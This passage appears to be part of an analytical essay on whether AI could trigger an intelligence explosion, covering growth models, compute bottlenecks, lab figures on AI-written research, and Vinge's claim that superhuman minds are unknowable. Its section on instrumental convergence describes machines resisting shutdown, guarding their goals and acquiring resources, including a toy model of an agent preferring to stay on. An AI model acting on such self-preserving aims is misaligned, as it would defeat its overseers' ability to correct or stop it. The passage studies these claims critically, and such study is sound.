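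Explosive growth here means growth faster than exponential. It occurs if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, states this condition in terms of money: each dollar the economy spends on running AI models must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

A simplified version with one kind of technology shows how this can happen while people still do most tasks. Suppose that capital accounts for 40% of production and labour for 60%, and that machines take over a share f of the tasks in both production and research. If the economy uses 1% more machines and other capital, output rises directly by 0.4 + 0.6f per cent. Research effort rises by f per cent, which in the long run improves technology by r·f per cent. Growth is explosive if the total is more than 1%:

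0.4 + 0.6f + r·f > 1

Machines need to do more than 37.5% of the tasks when r = 1, but only 17% when r = 3.

The full model's inputs are the labour share of the economy, how quickly returns diminish in each field of technology, and the share of tasks that machines do in each sector. Using published estimates of returns to research, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if machines take over 13% of tasks in every sector. At 8%, the long-run growth rate only doubles, so most of the effect comes near the threshold. Automating a task in chip research, where returns have diminished slowly in the past, brings the economy about ten times closer to explosive growth than automating a task in making final goods.

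They also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. When AI systems do all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

Someone who doubts that machines can match people can still question both numbers. The six-year simulation assumes that machines do all software research, which such a person denies. The 13% figure leaves most tasks to people, but it assumes an elasticity of 1, so that machine work can always make up for slow human work. History gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because machines have taken over far more than 13% of the tasks that workers did two centuries ago, and growth did not explode.

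Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important, and cite work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti on how weak links restrain growth. When the elasticity is below 1, each addition to the machine workforce adds less to output than the one before. In the formula with σ = 0.5, 1% more automated work at first raises output by 0.8%. After a tenfold increase in automated work, another 1% adds only 0.29%, and after a hundredfold increase it adds 0.04%. They answer that machines may take over new tasks fast enough to offset this decline. The argument is sound, but it makes the explosion depend on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, and the feasibility objection is a claim about that speed. They also note that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the infinity.

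### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Inputs other than human labour could also be weak links. AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on computers, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that limits on computing power for experiments, and on training data, may slow software progress even after machines do the research. How much a shortage of computing power slows progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. If the two had equal weight and an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would only double research output.

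In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and their two models gave opposite results. In the basic model, labour and computing power replaced each other easily, which would allow software to improve explosively on existing chips. The other assumed that useful experiments have to be about as large as the best current AI models. Those AI models had grown along with the companies' computers, so the number of experiments a company could run had risen much less than its computing power. On that assumption, labour and computing power were complements, and the supply of chips would hold back an explosion.

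Four companies is a small sample, and they bought computers and hired researchers at the same time. Their records therefore give hardly any evidence of what would happen if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same.

Much of the disagreement is about how small a useful experiment can be. One reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can try most ideas on small models, and that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with fixed computing power. This is plausible for improvements that work at every scale. But some methods succeed in small models and fail in large ones, and researchers can find that out only by training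 a large one.

Another reply is that computing power will not stay fixed. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022. In their earlier article on automated AI research, Davidson and colleagues describe two further feedback loops, one through better chip technology and one through producing more chips. These would relieve a shortage of computing power, although building factories takes much longer than writing programs.

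Whitfill and Tom Cunningham later wrote the note on self-improvement for METR. They consider bottlenecks in data, experiments, and the computing power for training and running models. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That claim is modest, and a bottleneck could still exist even if the evidence for it is weak.

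Shortening the time research takes may be harder than adding chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* stresses that researchers cannot do everything at once. If an experiment depends on the result of the previous one, a second team cannot start it early. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly concludes that when research is very fast, the time needed to develop each generation of models limits the rate of improvement. If training and testing a new model takes three months, there can be only four generations a year, however many researchers work on each.

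In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated researchers who differed in how well they chose which hypothesis to test. Each test took the same time whoever ran it. A researcher who always picked the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, but needed 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Because Luuk built the fixed testing time into the simulation, the result illustrates how testing time can limit the speedup from better choices, but doesn't show how much this matters in practice. Luuk expects the limit to be weaker in purely digital work. AI research is digital, but its tests range from programs that run in seconds to training runs that take months.

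### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. A person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

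The companies produced these measures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. None of the measures is f in the formula, the share of working time that disappears when machines take over. If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI instantly writes 80% of the code, the researcher saves 24% of the time, and research goes 1.3 times as fast, not the 5 times that an f of 80% would give. Checking the code reduces the gain further. AI may also write code that nobody would otherwise have written, which raises its share of the code without saving time. People still spend time supervising the work that Claude "leads."

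Public tests, many of them collected in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), offer a partial check. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks it more likely than not that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. On one of Anthropic's tasks, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These results show a very large gain in efficiency on a task that machines could already do, but they do not show how many other tasks machines can do.

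On a broader test, AI systems had to turn small, partly trained models into useful ones. The best systems' models scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, while those made by human experts scored 51%. Clark concludes that AI can automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that how much of AI research it can automate is not yet clear.

He also argues that machines may not need the missing part. He says that most progress in AI comes from making a working system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that radical ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. An AI system that never had such an idea could therefore still improve its successors, though more slowly. This is a good reason to expect continued progress from uncreative machines, but not to expect it to keep accelerating, because ideas that now take up a small part of researchers'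 time could cause most of the delay once the engineering takes no time.

### A claim about the last tasks

The feasibility objection still holds in a narrower form. An ability that people have and machines lack can stop an intelligence explosion only if it is necessary for improving AI, other work is a poor substitute for it, and people cannot supply it quickly themselves.

One candidate is judgement about research, which was the weak point of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. Cunningham and colleagues list "research taste and vision" among the things their model of self-improvement does not yet include. How much this judgement matters depends partly on how long it takes. It is a small part of the work if a good researcher can choose between a hundred machine-written proposals in an hour, but a large part if she must first spend months doing the experiments herself, and faster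 machines will not shorten that time.

The objector also has to claim that this remaining work will stop shrinking, since the limit on speed rises whenever machines take over more of it. Even a permanent limit could be high. If people always have to do 1% of AI research, and have to do it in sequence, research could still go up to 100 times as fast. At that limit, a century's work at the present pace would take a year.

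## Whether superhuman minds are unknowable

Growth models describe how fast machines might improve, but not what the improved machines would do. According to the unknowability objection, nobody can know that. People who raise it may mean any of four claims:

- Nobody can predict the particular acts of a mind far superior to human minds.
- Nobody can predict the results of those acts.
- Nobody could understand such a mind's reasons, even if it explained them.
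- Nobody can know anything about the world it would make.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. A passenger who cannot predict every turn a taxi driver will take can still predict that the taxi will reach the airport. Chess commentators may fail to foresee a champion's move but understand it once he explains it. Only the claim about the world would make every forecast beyond a singularity useless.

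### Vinge's goldfish

Vinge first met the problem when writing fiction. In the 1960s he published a story about connecting a brain to a computer's data, and he also tried to write one about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the second story in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on reasoning about smarter agents, quotes Vinge's account of this. His difficulty was mainly with particular acts and thoughts, since a novelist of ordinary ability can easily write that a genius won the war with a theory but cannot invent the theory.

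Vinge drew a much broader conclusion. *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995) quotes him as saying that once people make machines smarter than any human, things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

Vinge's main argument was a comparison, which More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. If Mark Twain were brought forward to 1997, someone could explain to him how the world worked in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge thought ordinary progress left people in Twain's position, while progress after the singularity would leave them in the goldfish's. The comparison is about understanding rather than prediction, since Twain could not have predicted the world of 1997 either.

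Vinge's argument for unknowability also applies only to some superhuman minds. In his 1993 essay, he used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human's that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something more. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. But a human mind running at high speed would still think human thoughts, and people could follow them given enough time. In 1998 Vinge accepted that the most conservative version of emulated people would be only weakly superhuman. His argument therefore barely applies to whole brain emulation unless the emulations go on to change themselves.

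### Whether people resemble the goldfish

In the 1998 exchange, Hanson replied that Vinge had misdescribed the gap between people and goldfish. Goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly, not because people are some distance above them on a scale of intelligence. Humans have general language, which can express a huge range of ideas, including ideas about minds unlike their own. Hanson thought that anyone who can think abstractly and knows enough about minds in general can understand the general nature of a more capable mind. Groups can also understand things that no member understands alone.

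Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition. He had also come to take seriously a less mysterious kind of superhuman, whose self-aware part might be no deeper than a person's. It would make decisions using the results of vast unconscious processing, much as people rely on intuition. Hanson wrote on 7 September that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and turned to his own doubts about how fast change would come.

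But Vinge kept the stronger view. In an interview after he retired from teaching, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the singularity was "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. He used the goldfish analogy again in a 2008 interview, which Orban published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, and said he was closer than most people to the view that nobody can see past the singularity.

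Hanson's reply has a gap, because general language may not be the last threshold. Perhaps a further ability separates superior minds from people as sharply as language separates people from goldfish, and people would not know what they lacked. This is only a possibility, and the goldfish comparison gives no reason to believe it, because the comparison works only if people already have grounds for thinking they lack such an ability.

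Bostrom began his reply by arguing that if knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible, nobody has a reason to try to make that world a good one, since nobody can tell what any present action would do to it. This doesn't prove that such knowledge exists, because people may badly need knowledge they have no way to get. But it does reveal a tension in Vinge's position, since two of his own remarks make sense only if people can do better than guess. In his 1993 essay he told readers that they have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", and in his 1998 replies he called speculation about superhumans a matter of life and death if the transition is slow.

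Bostrom also made predictions, several of which Yampolskiy (2019) quotes in *Unpredictability of AI*. A superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. Most importantly, their makers could influence their values, and beings with very advanced technology would reshape the world to suit their values. Someone who knew the makers' values could therefore narrow the future down to a few possibilities. Bostrom recognised that this assumed no serious mistake in building the machine, and that even someone who knew its values might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would best satisfy them.

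### What a weaker chess player can predict

Chess offers a way to test the claims about acts and results separately. Most chess organisations use a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating advantage | Expected share of the points |
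|---|---|
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Real results fit the formula only roughly, but well enough to be useful. A player rated 400 points below his opponent can therefore expect to lose heavily, but he cannot predict the moves that will beat him. He will guess some of them, such as an obvious recapture, but even with 90% accuracy on each move, his chance of guessing 40 in a row would be about 1.5%.

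Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to illustrate why a weaker player cannot predict a stronger player's every move. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to predict its moves without a machine's help. As they improved the program, they became less sure of its next move and more sure that it would win.

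Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, and he describes a puzzle it raises in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. A weak chess player who tries to guess Kasparov's next move can only look for the best move he can find himself. He would make the same guess for an ordinary grandmaster, even if he believes that Kasparov is the better player. Because of that belief, he expects Kasparov to win more often, although he cannot derive this from his guesses about the moves.

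*Vingean uncertainty* makes the point with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. On every turn, an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought was bad, he concludes that he has probably missed something, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, he concludes that it is probably bad.

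A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Seq Rerun: Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins behave the same way. Nobody can predict a single toss, but the share of heads in 1,000 tosses will be between 45% and 55% about 99.8% of the time. The reader is right that unpredictable steps can produce a predictable total without any intelligence. But the coin forecast can be calculated from the probability of each toss. The observer's probabilities for each of Deep Blue's moves also describe RandomBlue, so to forecast a win for Deep Blue he must also believe that it chooses moves because they lead to a win.

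So the claim that a superhuman mind's acts cannot be foreseen still stands, at least where a problem leaves room for superior play. It fails in noughts and crosses, because a careful person knows the best reply to every move and a superhuman player could do no better. The claim that the results cannot be foreseen fails in chess but is harder to refute elsewhere. The forecast that Deep Blue will win relies on a long record of earlier games, rules that neither side can change during play, and knowledge of what the program is trying to do. With a new superhuman mind, people might have none of these.

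### Proofs of unpredictability

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the observation about Deep Blue into a general proof about acts. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could make the same decisions.
3. The person would then be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

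The third step does not always hold. Someone who needs a year to work out what a machine will decide in a second can predict its decisions without being as intelligent, and someone who runs a second copy of the program can predict them perfectly without understanding the program at all. The proof needs to specify that the person has no extra time and no such help.

Even then, the argument shows only that nobody can predict every decision a superintelligence makes. People could still predict many of them. For example, anybody can predict that a superintelligence trying to answer correctly will give 4 as the sum of 2 and 2. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance and can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps, just as they predict ordinary physical processes without tracking atoms. He therefore defends the claim that people cannot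 predict all of a superintelligence's specific acts, but rejects the claim that they can know nothing about it.

A mind also need not be superior to be unpredictable. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a system less competent than people overall may still surprise them if it searches among possibilities that people find hard to handle.

Yampolskiy also cites results from the theory of computation, including Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem covers questions about what a program does, not how it is written. No single method can answer such a question correctly for all programs, unless the answer is the same for every program.

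Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it would ever print the word "attack". For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P silently and prints "attack" when P finishes. Running the checker on the second program would then tell us whether P ever stops. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved to be impossible.

This result concerns a method for *all* programs, so people may still be able to prove things about a particular one. Anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print "attack". In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. Engineers can also restrict themselves to programs they know how to analyse.

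Rice's theorem also has nothing to do with intelligence, so it gives no reason to expect that a superhuman program will be harder to analyse than a stupid one of the same length. Even some very short programs are hard to predict. One halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd, then repeats until it reaches 1. The steps are simple arithmetic, but mathematicians worked for decades without settling whether the process always stops.

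In practice, it is much harder to prove how a system will behave when people train it instead of writing it line by line. Nobody has a proof about a large neural network comparable to the one for seL4. This seriously limits what we know now, but Rice's theorem does not show that the limit is permanent.

### When the goal is unknown

An observer who predicts that Deep Blue will win has to assume that it wants to. Suppose a player rated 400 points higher has a 30% chance of having taken a bribe to lose, and that he always succeeds if he tries. His expected share of the points is

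0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.64

This is the same forecast as for an honest player rated only 100 points higher. Greater skill doesn't help much either, since even a perfect player's expected share could not exceed 70%. If the observer does not know what a superior mind wants, its superiority does not make the results of its actions easier to foresee.

Participants in the Extropians discussions raised this problem in 1998. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, praised a paper in which Hanson derived some behaviour after the singularity mathematically, but objected that it began with unsupported assumptions about how a superintelligence would be organised and what would motivate it. A message that Hanson quotes in the same thread goes further and expresses doubt that even Darwinian evolution would still apply. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, similarly thought people could debate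 whether a singularity would happen, but could not rationally debate any assumption about life afterwards. He later abandoned that position in his account of Vingean uncertainty, which allows people to predict results from goals.

Hanson's approach can answer part of Clemmensen's objection. Where many independent beings compete for resources, those that want to expand will occupy more of the available space than those that do not, so an observer can predict the expansion without knowing what most of them want. But the argument requires competition, so it would not apply if a single mind were powerful enough to prevent any rival from appearing, as Bostrom suspected might happen.

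### Aims that most goals share

People could also make forecasts without knowing a machine's goal if most goals required the same intermediate steps. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any advanced machine with goals would try to improve itself, protect itself, keep its goals unchanged and acquire resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this. Bostrom developed a similar list in 2012. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paper clips can both do more with more computers. Neither can do much toward its original goal after someone switches it off or gives it a different one. This claim is usually called instrumental convergence.

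*Vingean uncertainty* gives an example in which the observer knows nothing about the goal. Someone who found a huge alien machine might recognise metal pipes, and superconducting cables that carry power efficiently. This would be good evidence that a capable mind had designed the machine for some purpose, even if nobody could guess the purpose. The example works because every builder has to deal with the same physics. But someone who knows that a machine collects energy well still does not know whether it will leave any for others.

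A simple model shows how convergence might work. An agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its preferences among the ten outcomes are random, its favourite is one of the nine 90% of the time, so it will usually choose to stay on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved similar results in 2021 for a wide class of simplified decision problems.

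The model's result depends on how one counts outcomes. Events continue after the agent is switched off, and the agent may have preferences about them. If the world could also go nine ways after the agent is off, and the agent could choose among them just before being switched off, it prefers to stay on only half the time. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined such cases more generally and found that agents with random desires would tend to leave less to chance, keep more choices open and preserve their desires. He did not find a general tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

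Designers also do not choose goals at random. A machine whose only goal is to finish one calculation by the end of the day has little use for another galaxy's resources, while one with a large, open-ended goal has much more. Convergence is therefore plausible for machines that plan far ahead and always benefit from more resources, but not for every possible mind. Yampolskiy's paper goes too far in calling these intermediate aims "universal" and in claiming, without argument, that they all reduce to a drive to become as intelligent as possible.

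Bostrom himself stressed that convergence does not make behaviour easy to predict, because a superintelligence might pursue a familiar aim by means nobody has thought of. An observer may know that a machine will protect itself but not whether it will hide, bargain or make itself useful, and these would have very different results for people. The claim that nobody can predict results is therefore wrong in general, but it is close to the truth for a powerful mind whose goals nobody knows.

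### Whether people could follow the reasons

Even if a superior mind explained itself, people might not be able to understand the explanation. The philosopher Colin McGinn has argued that some truths may be closed to human minds. In his terms, a mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that theory. A monkey can understand things a rat cannot, and people can understand things a monkey cannot. Human brains also evolved, so it would be surprising if they had no such limits. In 1989 McGinn proposed that the link between the brain and consciousness is natural but closed to people in this way, and that another kind of mind might find it simple.

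The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain. Given enough time, and paper and machines to extend their memories, people can work through any computation that a universal computer can. Deutsch concludes that a superior mind could think faster than people and keep more in mind at once, but could not have ideas that people were unable to understand. He compares belief in a realm beyond human explanation to belief in the supernatural.

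It is doubtful that people could understand a superhuman mind just because they could carry out its computations. A person with enough paper could perform every operation of a superhuman program by hand, but the man in Searle's Chinese room also follows every rule without understanding Chinese. Deutsch therefore needs a separate argument that people can grasp the explanation, not just reproduce the calculation. He offers their record of creating new explanations, which is impressive but covers only the problems they have solved. McGinn's evidence for limits on human understanding is also inconclusive. Animals show that some minds have limits, but not that a species with general language has limits of the same kind. The long failure to explain consciousness may mean only that the problem is hard.

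Even if Deutsch is right, time and memory limit what a person can understand. Someone who read a page a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 2,900 years to read a billion pages, so no one could finish an explanation of that length, even if people could understand it in principle. Groups could divide the reading, as companies divide the knowledge needed to build an airliner, but no member would understand the whole.

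Many explanations will be much shorter than the work behind them, as Claude's shortening of the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis suggests. A computer can check such a proof, so people can have good reason to accept a conclusion before anyone understands why it is true. This kind of checking relies on the exact standard that mathematics has, so it would not help much with a superior mind's advice about how people should live.

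Whether people could understand a superior mind's reasons, given enough time, is therefore still an open question. Very likely, though, some of those reasons will be ones that nobody has time to follow in full.

### What people can know about the later world

The broadest of the four claims is the easiest to refute, since one reliable piece of knowledge is enough and physics provides several. Michael Nielsen, another of Hanson's thirteen commentators, argued that people can at least use the laws of physics to rule out possibilities. Yampolskiy reports a similar argument that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

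AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes a limit on prediction. Each collision magnifies any error in the ball's position, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing its starting position and speed exactly, so after enough collisions no mind can predict where the ball will go. A good player can still control the ball without predicting the whole game, by watching it and correcting its path with the flippers. A superior mind could do the same, or it could rebuild the table.

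A defender of Vinge can answer that present science may be wrong. Yampolskiy quotes the comparison that people of the tenth century could not have anticipated the powers of the twentieth, and the question of why this generation should be the first to know the true laws of nature. This is a good reason to doubt any long list of things a superintelligence could never do, but not to doubt everything. Tenth-century builders knew nothing about radio, but they were right that an unsupported stone falls, and this is still true even though later discoveries changed the explanation.

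Hal Finney, who took part in the 1998 discussion, argued that even insects know something about people in the sense that matters to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, which protects them fairly well from humans. Cockroaches and lice do well around people. These insects don't understand what a city is for, but their instincts fit the few features of human behaviour that their lives depend on. Finney concluded that people could likewise predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without understanding the thoughts behind it.

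However, his examples are species that survived, and their instincts had many generations to adjust. The dodo had no instinct to avoid people and died out within about a century of human settlement on Mauritius. A species can know some things about a superior one, but it may not know the facts its survival depends on.

Bostrom's prediction about space is more specific and much less certain. Vinge suggested to Kelly that people see no alien civilisations because advanced ones become too strange for anyone to interact with. If Bostrom is right, a superintelligence that had arisen long enough ago and near enough would have reached Earth or become visible by now. Astronomers would see no sign of one if none had arisen within range, but also if superintelligences usually stay at home, and they cannot yet tell these two cases apart.

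Forecasts are more likely to be right when they leave out detail. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. For some automata, the only way to find out what every cell will do is to run the whole process. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks and found simpler rules that correctly described the large-scale pattern of some of these systems. A society of superhuman minds might also have large-scale regularities, perhaps in its total economic output, which growth models forecast.

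## What growth models can and cannot forecast beyond human level

Economists forecast next year's output without knowing what firms will invent. Defenders of growth models can answer the unknowability objection similarly, because estimating how fast total output will grow doesn't require foreseeing what a superhuman mind will invent.

Totals are often easier to forecast than their parts because errors offset each other, since one technology may do better than expected when another disappoints. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a sum of four exponential curves to estimates of world output up to 1900 and extended it to 2000. The curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold over that century, and it grew 37-fold. Nobody in 1900 could have listed the antibiotics, airliners and computers that contributed to the increase.

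This test is less impressive than it looks, because Hanson chose the type of equation after he knew how the century had gone, and the equation he prefers predicted only a 22-fold increase. Errors also offset each other only when many separate technologies contribute to the total. This offsetting would do little to correct a forecast that missed a single change affecting everything at once, as a singularity would.

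### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson designed his preferred equation to allow for such changes. He treats economic history as a sequence of growth modes, periods in which output doubles at a steady rate. Each new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and eventually dominates it. He fitted three modes to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it begins to dominate | Speed relative to the previous mode |
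|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these two factors, the economy will double every 9 or 16 days. Hanson also compares hunting with the much slower growth of animal brains before it, which gives 15 days. The three results are close together, but he concedes that brain size is not directly comparable with output. Without the brain comparison, the forecast is based on two transitions.

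The date is even less certain than the speed. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. When Hanson used only the data up to 1900, his equation gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but it put the date of industry's dominance at about 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. In the December 2000 version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

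The 6.3 years is also the doubling time that the fitted equation approaches once industry has fully taken over, not one that anyone has observed. The equation implies that world output should have doubled in about 13 years from 2000, but it took until 2019, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). If industry's real doubling time is 19 years, Hanson's reasoning gives a next doubling time between four weeks and five months. That would still be an extraordinary change, but the range is much wider than a few days.

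Hanson's forecast can at least be proved wrong. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicts that within about a century the economy will shift, in less than five years, to doubling every month or faster. He does not name the technology that would cause this shift.

### Limits that physics sets

Some limits apply whatever minds exist, provided present physics is right. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation that expands in all directions can reach at most a sphere whose radius grows by one light-year a year. As Sandberg points out, the volume within reach then grows no faster than the cube of time:

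V = (4/3)·π·c³·t³

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time since the expansion began. The volume grows by about 3% a year after 100 years, but by only 0.3% after 1,000 years. Resources therefore cannot keep growing exponentially forever, however intelligent their owners are.

If the economy grew as fast as Hanson forecasts, this limit would matter almost at once. A ship travelling at nearly the speed of light would take more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. In that time, an economy that doubled every two weeks would double about 110 times, growing by a factor of about 10^33 using only the solar system's resources.

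Physics also limits how much information a given amount of matter can hold. The limit is about 10^43 bits for an object with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre. A hard disk that weighs about a kilogram holds roughly 10^14 bits, so storage could double nearly a hundred times before reaching the limit. That would take about two centuries at one doubling every two years, but less than four years at one doubling every two weeks.

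These are limits on matter, energy and information. Sandberg notes that it is less obvious whether culture or "pure value" has a ceiling, since people might value new works more highly without using more matter to make them. The physical limits are also much too loose to show how far progress will go in its first few years.

### Parameters measured on people

Below those limits, a forecast of software progress depends mainly on the returns to research, r. In the software model, r is λ/β, where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. The long records economists use to estimate r all come from research led by people, and both λ and β could change when machines become the researchers.

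A million copies of one AI system might all have the same idea, and so duplicate more work than a million people would, which would lower λ. They might also share every result instantly, which would reduce duplication and raise λ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5 for human researchers, r is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If λ is 0.4 for machines and β is unchanged, r is 0.8 and progress slows.

The software model also treats an increase in researchers' ability as an increase in their number. Superhuman researchers might find ideas that no number of people would have found, or they might soon run out of ideas to find. We can't tell which from evidence about human research. The unknowability objection therefore regains some force, because forecasters need to know how good superhuman researchers will be at inventing, even if they don't need to know what those researchers will invent.

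A parameter may already have changed in this way once, when falling birth rates ended the long acceleration of human population. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* adds that population could not double in much less than 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility, but that such biological limits might matter less once machines can replace human workers. The link between wealth and the number of workers could then become stronger than it ever was. Past data don't show how large such a change would be or when it would happen.

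### Small differences in r

Even if r does not change, a long forecast requires a very exact value of it. Comparing one value just above the threshold of 1 with another just below it illustrates this, assuming that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

| Improvement | Time if r = 1.05 | Time if r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| Million-fold | 7.4 years | 14.5 years |
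| Infinite | 15.4 years | Never |

After 2.3 years, software has improved 32-fold in the case that ends in a singularity and 21-fold in the slower case. A small error in the starting speed could hide that difference. If the first doubling in the slower case took five months instead of six, software would improve 32-fold in 2.2 years, slightly sooner than in the singularity case.

The gap becomes obvious only later. After 7.4 years, software is a million times as efficient in the faster case and about 4,300 times as efficient in the slower one. Forecasters who are unsure whether r is 0.95 or 1.05 can therefore roughly forecast the next two years but not the next ten. Published estimates of r have a much wider range of uncertainty than 0.95 to 1.05.

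### A prediction horizon without superhuman minds

Vinge expected a prediction horizon because he expected superhuman minds, but in 2006 Kay Hamacher derived one from ordinary markets. In Sandberg's account, Hamacher objected that models like Moravec's describe the whole economy with one or two quantities and leave out competition, coordination and the allocation of resources. He instead used a cobweb model, in which producers react to prices after a delay. For example, when wheat is expensive, farmers plant more. The next harvest is large and the price falls, so they plant less, and the price rises again.

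The model has two steps, which repeat every season:

next price = D(present quantity)

next quantity = S⁻¹(next price)

D gives the price that buyers will pay for a given quantity. S gives the price at which producers will supply a given quantity, and its inverse, S⁻¹, gives the quantity they will supply at a given price. Depending on the shapes of D and S, the market may settle at one price, repeat a cycle or behave chaotically. A chaotic market is deterministic, but any error in measuring its present state grows exponentially.

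If errors double every season, for instance, an initial error of 0.1% exceeds 50% after nine seasons. Measuring the market a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about ten seasons. Hamacher found that such a limit on forecasting became more likely as he changed the model to imitate new products replacing old ones. Rapid technical change could therefore make markets less predictable even if nobody ever builds a machine more intelligent than a person.

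This weakens Vinge's case for a special connection between superintelligence and unpredictability. It does not make forecasting easier, but the horizon may apply only to details. A chaotic price can stay within fixed limits and have a predictable average, just as people can know the usual temperature in July without knowing the weather on a given day ten years from now. Hamacher's model cannot show whether the growth of a whole economy is predictable in this way, because it describes a fluctuating market rather than a growing economy.

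### How such forecasts have done

The best-known failures are hyperbolic curves like von Foerster's, which reach infinity at a definite date. World population stopped following them around 1970. Sergey Kapitza removed the infinity by adding a limit on how fast humans can reproduce, but only after the original curves had failed. His revised curve put the turning point of population growth in 2000.

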